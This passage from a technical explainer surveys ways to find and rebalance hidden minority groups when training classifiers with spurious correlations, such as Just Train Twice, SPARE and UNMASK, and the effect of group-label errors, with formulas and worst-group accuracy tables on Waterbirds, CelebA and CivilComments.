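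Random replacements did much worse in a second test, where Liu and colleagues grouped pictures only by whether the background matched the bird. About 97% of the matching errors are waterbirds, but 77% of all matching training pictures are landbirds. Random replacement therefore swapped most of the waterbirds for landbirds, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this change in class balance may explain the drop. Both tests suggest that the method works by changing the group proportions, not by finding especially informative pictures.

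The list of errors also has to stay fixed for long enough. When Liu and colleagues updated it with the second network's errors every 50 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 88.6%. It was only 72.1% with updates every 20 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10, probably because minority pictures leave the list as soon as the network has memorised them.

A later variant tries to make the first network's errors more informative. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, gave each training example its own adjustable numbers and added them to the network's output during the first stage:

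$$\ell\big(f(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big).$$

Here $b_i$ holds the numbers for example $i$, and $\lambda$ controls their influence. Training can fit a difficult example by adjusting $b_i$, so the network itself doesn't have to fit it as closely. The method then removes these numbers, finds the examples the network misclassifies, and continues training the same network with those examples upsampled. Li and colleagues also found that stopping training when the class accuracies were most similar caused little or no loss in worst-group accuracy.

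### Separating groups early in training

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues estimate the groups from the network's outputs after one or two epochs, without waiting for a useful set of errors. Their method, SPARE, relies on a theorem about a simple two-layer network. Early in training, the contributions of the core and spurious features to the output grow approximately as

$$\text{core}\propto t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad \text{spurious}\propto t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

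Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the strengths of the two features, and $n_c$ is the size of the class. The spurious feature appears in $n_{c,s}$ examples of that class and $n_{c',s}$ examples of the other class.

With two equal classes and a background that matches the label 95% of the time, the fractions are 0.50 for the bird and 0.45 for the background. The background therefore contributes more than the bird from the start if its squared strength is over 11% greater. It raises the score for the correct class in majority examples and lowers it in minority examples, so the scores for the two kinds of example diverge.

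SPARE uses this separation as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into clusters with similar outputs. A standard measure of how compact and distinct the clusters are determines their number.
3. Give each example a weight of one divided by the size of its cluster, raised to a power that depends on the same measure.
4. Train with sampling probabilities proportional to these weights.

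With a power of 1, all clusters are drawn equally often, and with a higher power, smaller clusters are drawn more often than larger ones. The table gives worst-group accuracies, including those for balancing with the true groups. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the label.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | True groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
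| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 85.0% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 73.9% |

SPARE did better than balancing the true groups on all four datasets, but this doesn't show that its estimated groups were better than the true ones, because the sampling rule also matters. When Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used the same SPARE groups on Waterbirds with the upsampling rule from Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.6% to 86.2%. A fairer test would apply SPARE's sampling rule to the true groups.

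SPARE improved most over Just Train Twice on UrbanCars. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues explain that Just Train Twice finds too few of the minority examples and must copy them heavily, which can strengthen a second correlation among them. When both the background and the object went against the label, accuracy was 9 points below average with SPARE and 40 to 52 points below with Just Train Twice, depending on when its first stage stopped.

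SPARE can also reveal a correlation that nobody has identified. On nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, its clusters showed that a network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. After resampling, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. Those percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 frog pictures, in which case the gain is three more pictures classified correctly.

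Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues still used group labels to choose between the first and second epoch for their benchmark results. For ImageNet, they inspected clusters from a few early epochs by eye instead.

### Testing a fully trained network

Both methods depend on stopping the first network at the right time. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, from August 2026, instead uses a network that has finished training. The paper's hypothesis is that such a network has memorised its answers for minority pictures, and that memorised answers are easier to disturb.

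The test blurs each training picture enough to remove fine detail and flags it if the predicted class changes. This splits each class into flagged and unflagged pictures, and a second training run draws the four resulting groups equally often. On Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of the pictures in both minority groups, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water.

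Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the second run used the true groups. The test flagged 462 pictures, but only 169 of them belonged to the minority groups, which contain 240 in total. The counts suggest that the false alarms did substantial harm, although the paper describes them as much less harmful than missed minority pictures. The test flagged about 255 landbirds on land and 130 on water. After balancing, water therefore appears behind only 18% of the sampled landbirds, compared with 74% of the sampled waterbirds. Without the false alarms, both figures would be close to 50%, even though the test missed 30% of the minority pictures.

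The remaining correlation may explain why accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only three points, to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using the true groups. All the results come from one dataset and one random seed, and none are compared directly with Just Train Twice or SPARE.

### Building groups for text

For text, a program can check for many possible spurious attributes, such as a negation word or an unusually long sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also from August 2026, automate the search for such attributes:

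1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. The programs run on the training data. A pattern stays on the list only if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits texts to remove each pattern while keeping their meaning. The pattern stays only if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.
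4. Each remaining pattern divides every class into texts with and without it. Subsetting makes these groups equal in size, and the method pools them over all patterns.

The third step checks whether the classifier uses the pattern. On two sets of film reviews, words of praise and criticism were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed this step. On CivilComments, the patterns included words for six of the eight labelled identities, but not "male" or "female".

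Ravuru and Srivastava then compared several ways of using the patterns. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the version of CivilComments with separate identities, averaged over three seeds. RoBERTa is a language model similar to BERT.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network fine-tuned on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
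| Embedding penalty from Park and colleagues | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Combination with a model that uses only the patterns | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Removal of the pattern directions from the features | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Retraining the last layer worked best and matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy from earlier work with hand-labelled groups. Part of the gain may come from balancing the classes, since making the groups equal in size also does this. The ten single words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults, and none named an identity, but groups built from them still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8%.

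The ranking changed for sentence pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of pairs in which shared words often suggest the wrong answer. Retraining the last layer was no better than ordinary training. The best method for BERT, which combined group weights with a model that uses only the patterns, raised accuracy by 12.6 points. No method was best for both tasks, and none of these experiments tested group upsampling itself.

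### How label errors dilute a small group

Suppose 10% of the background labels in Waterbirds are wrong, with errors equally likely for every picture. About 166 of the 184 landbirds on water keep the correct label, but about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are mislabeled "water". The group labeled as landbirds on water then has about 516 pictures, and only 32% of them show water.

Balancing draws this mixed group as often as the recorded landbirds on land, almost all of which have the correct label. Real landbirds on water therefore make up only 16% of the landbirds drawn, instead of the intended 50%. In general, if a minority makes up a share $m$ of its class and the error rate is $p$, the minority's recorded share is

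$$m'=(1-p)\,m+p\,(1-m),$$

and its real share after balancing is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{(1-p)\,m}{m'}+\frac{p\,m}{1-m'}\right).$$

These formulas are equivalent to those of Stromberg and colleagues for two equal classes. The table applies them to a minority of 5%.

| Error rate | Correct share of the recorded minority | Real minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% | 42% |
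| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

When the error rate in the group labels equals the minority's share of its class, half of the examples labeled as minority are mislabeled. In the earlier example, where the bird cue is right 80% of the time, an error rate of about 7.5% would be enough to make the ideal classifier follow the background again.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping attribute labels before applying deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method described earlier. They kept a correctly labelled set for tuning.

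| Error rate | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.8% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| 15% | 78.7% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 91.8% |

The errors did no harm on Waterbirds because the researchers retrained on validation pictures, where both backgrounds are already equally common in each class and random errors can't create an imbalance. This result doesn't show how errors affect balancing on the Waterbirds training set, where the calculation above applies. On MultiNLI, a 10% error rate removed nearly all the benefit of balancing. CivilComments was much less sensitive to errors because mentions of identities are common.

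When group labels are unreliable, ignoring them can work better. Stromberg and colleagues also used the errors of a heavily regularised last layer to estimate which examples belonged to the minority, then retrained that layer with more weight on those examples. This reached 83.5% on CelebA, about the same as group subsetting with 5% label errors. Replacing the L1 penalty in the first step with an L2 penalty lowered the result to 68.4%.

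### What a few correct labels still add

Most methods that estimate groups still need some correct group labels to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training tuned with group labels had higher worst-group accuracy than this on both datasets.

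A network trained on a small labelled set can also predict the missing group labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains such a network on part of the validation set and on the network's own confident predictions for unlabelled training examples. It adjusts the required confidence so that each estimated group contributes equally, since the majority groups would otherwise dominate. It then uses the network's predictions to label the whole training set and trains the final classifier with group DRO. The table compares worst-group accuracies for different amounts of labelled validation data.

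| Share of validation labels used | Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | Waterbirds, predicted labels | CelebA, Just Train Twice | CelebA, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

With true labels for the whole training set, group DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. Results with predicted labels were close, even when Nam and colleagues used only 10% of the Waterbirds validation set. They trained the predictor on 58 of those labelled pictures, including six from the worst group.

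With 5% of the CelebA validation set, the predictor recognised 75.7% of the blond men and 92.7% of the blond women. At those rates, the group labelled as blond men would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, random errors with a similar effect on the group did more harm. The difference could come from group DRO or from training the whole network. Another possible explanation is that the women mistaken for men shared some of the features that the classifier would otherwise have used as a shortcut.
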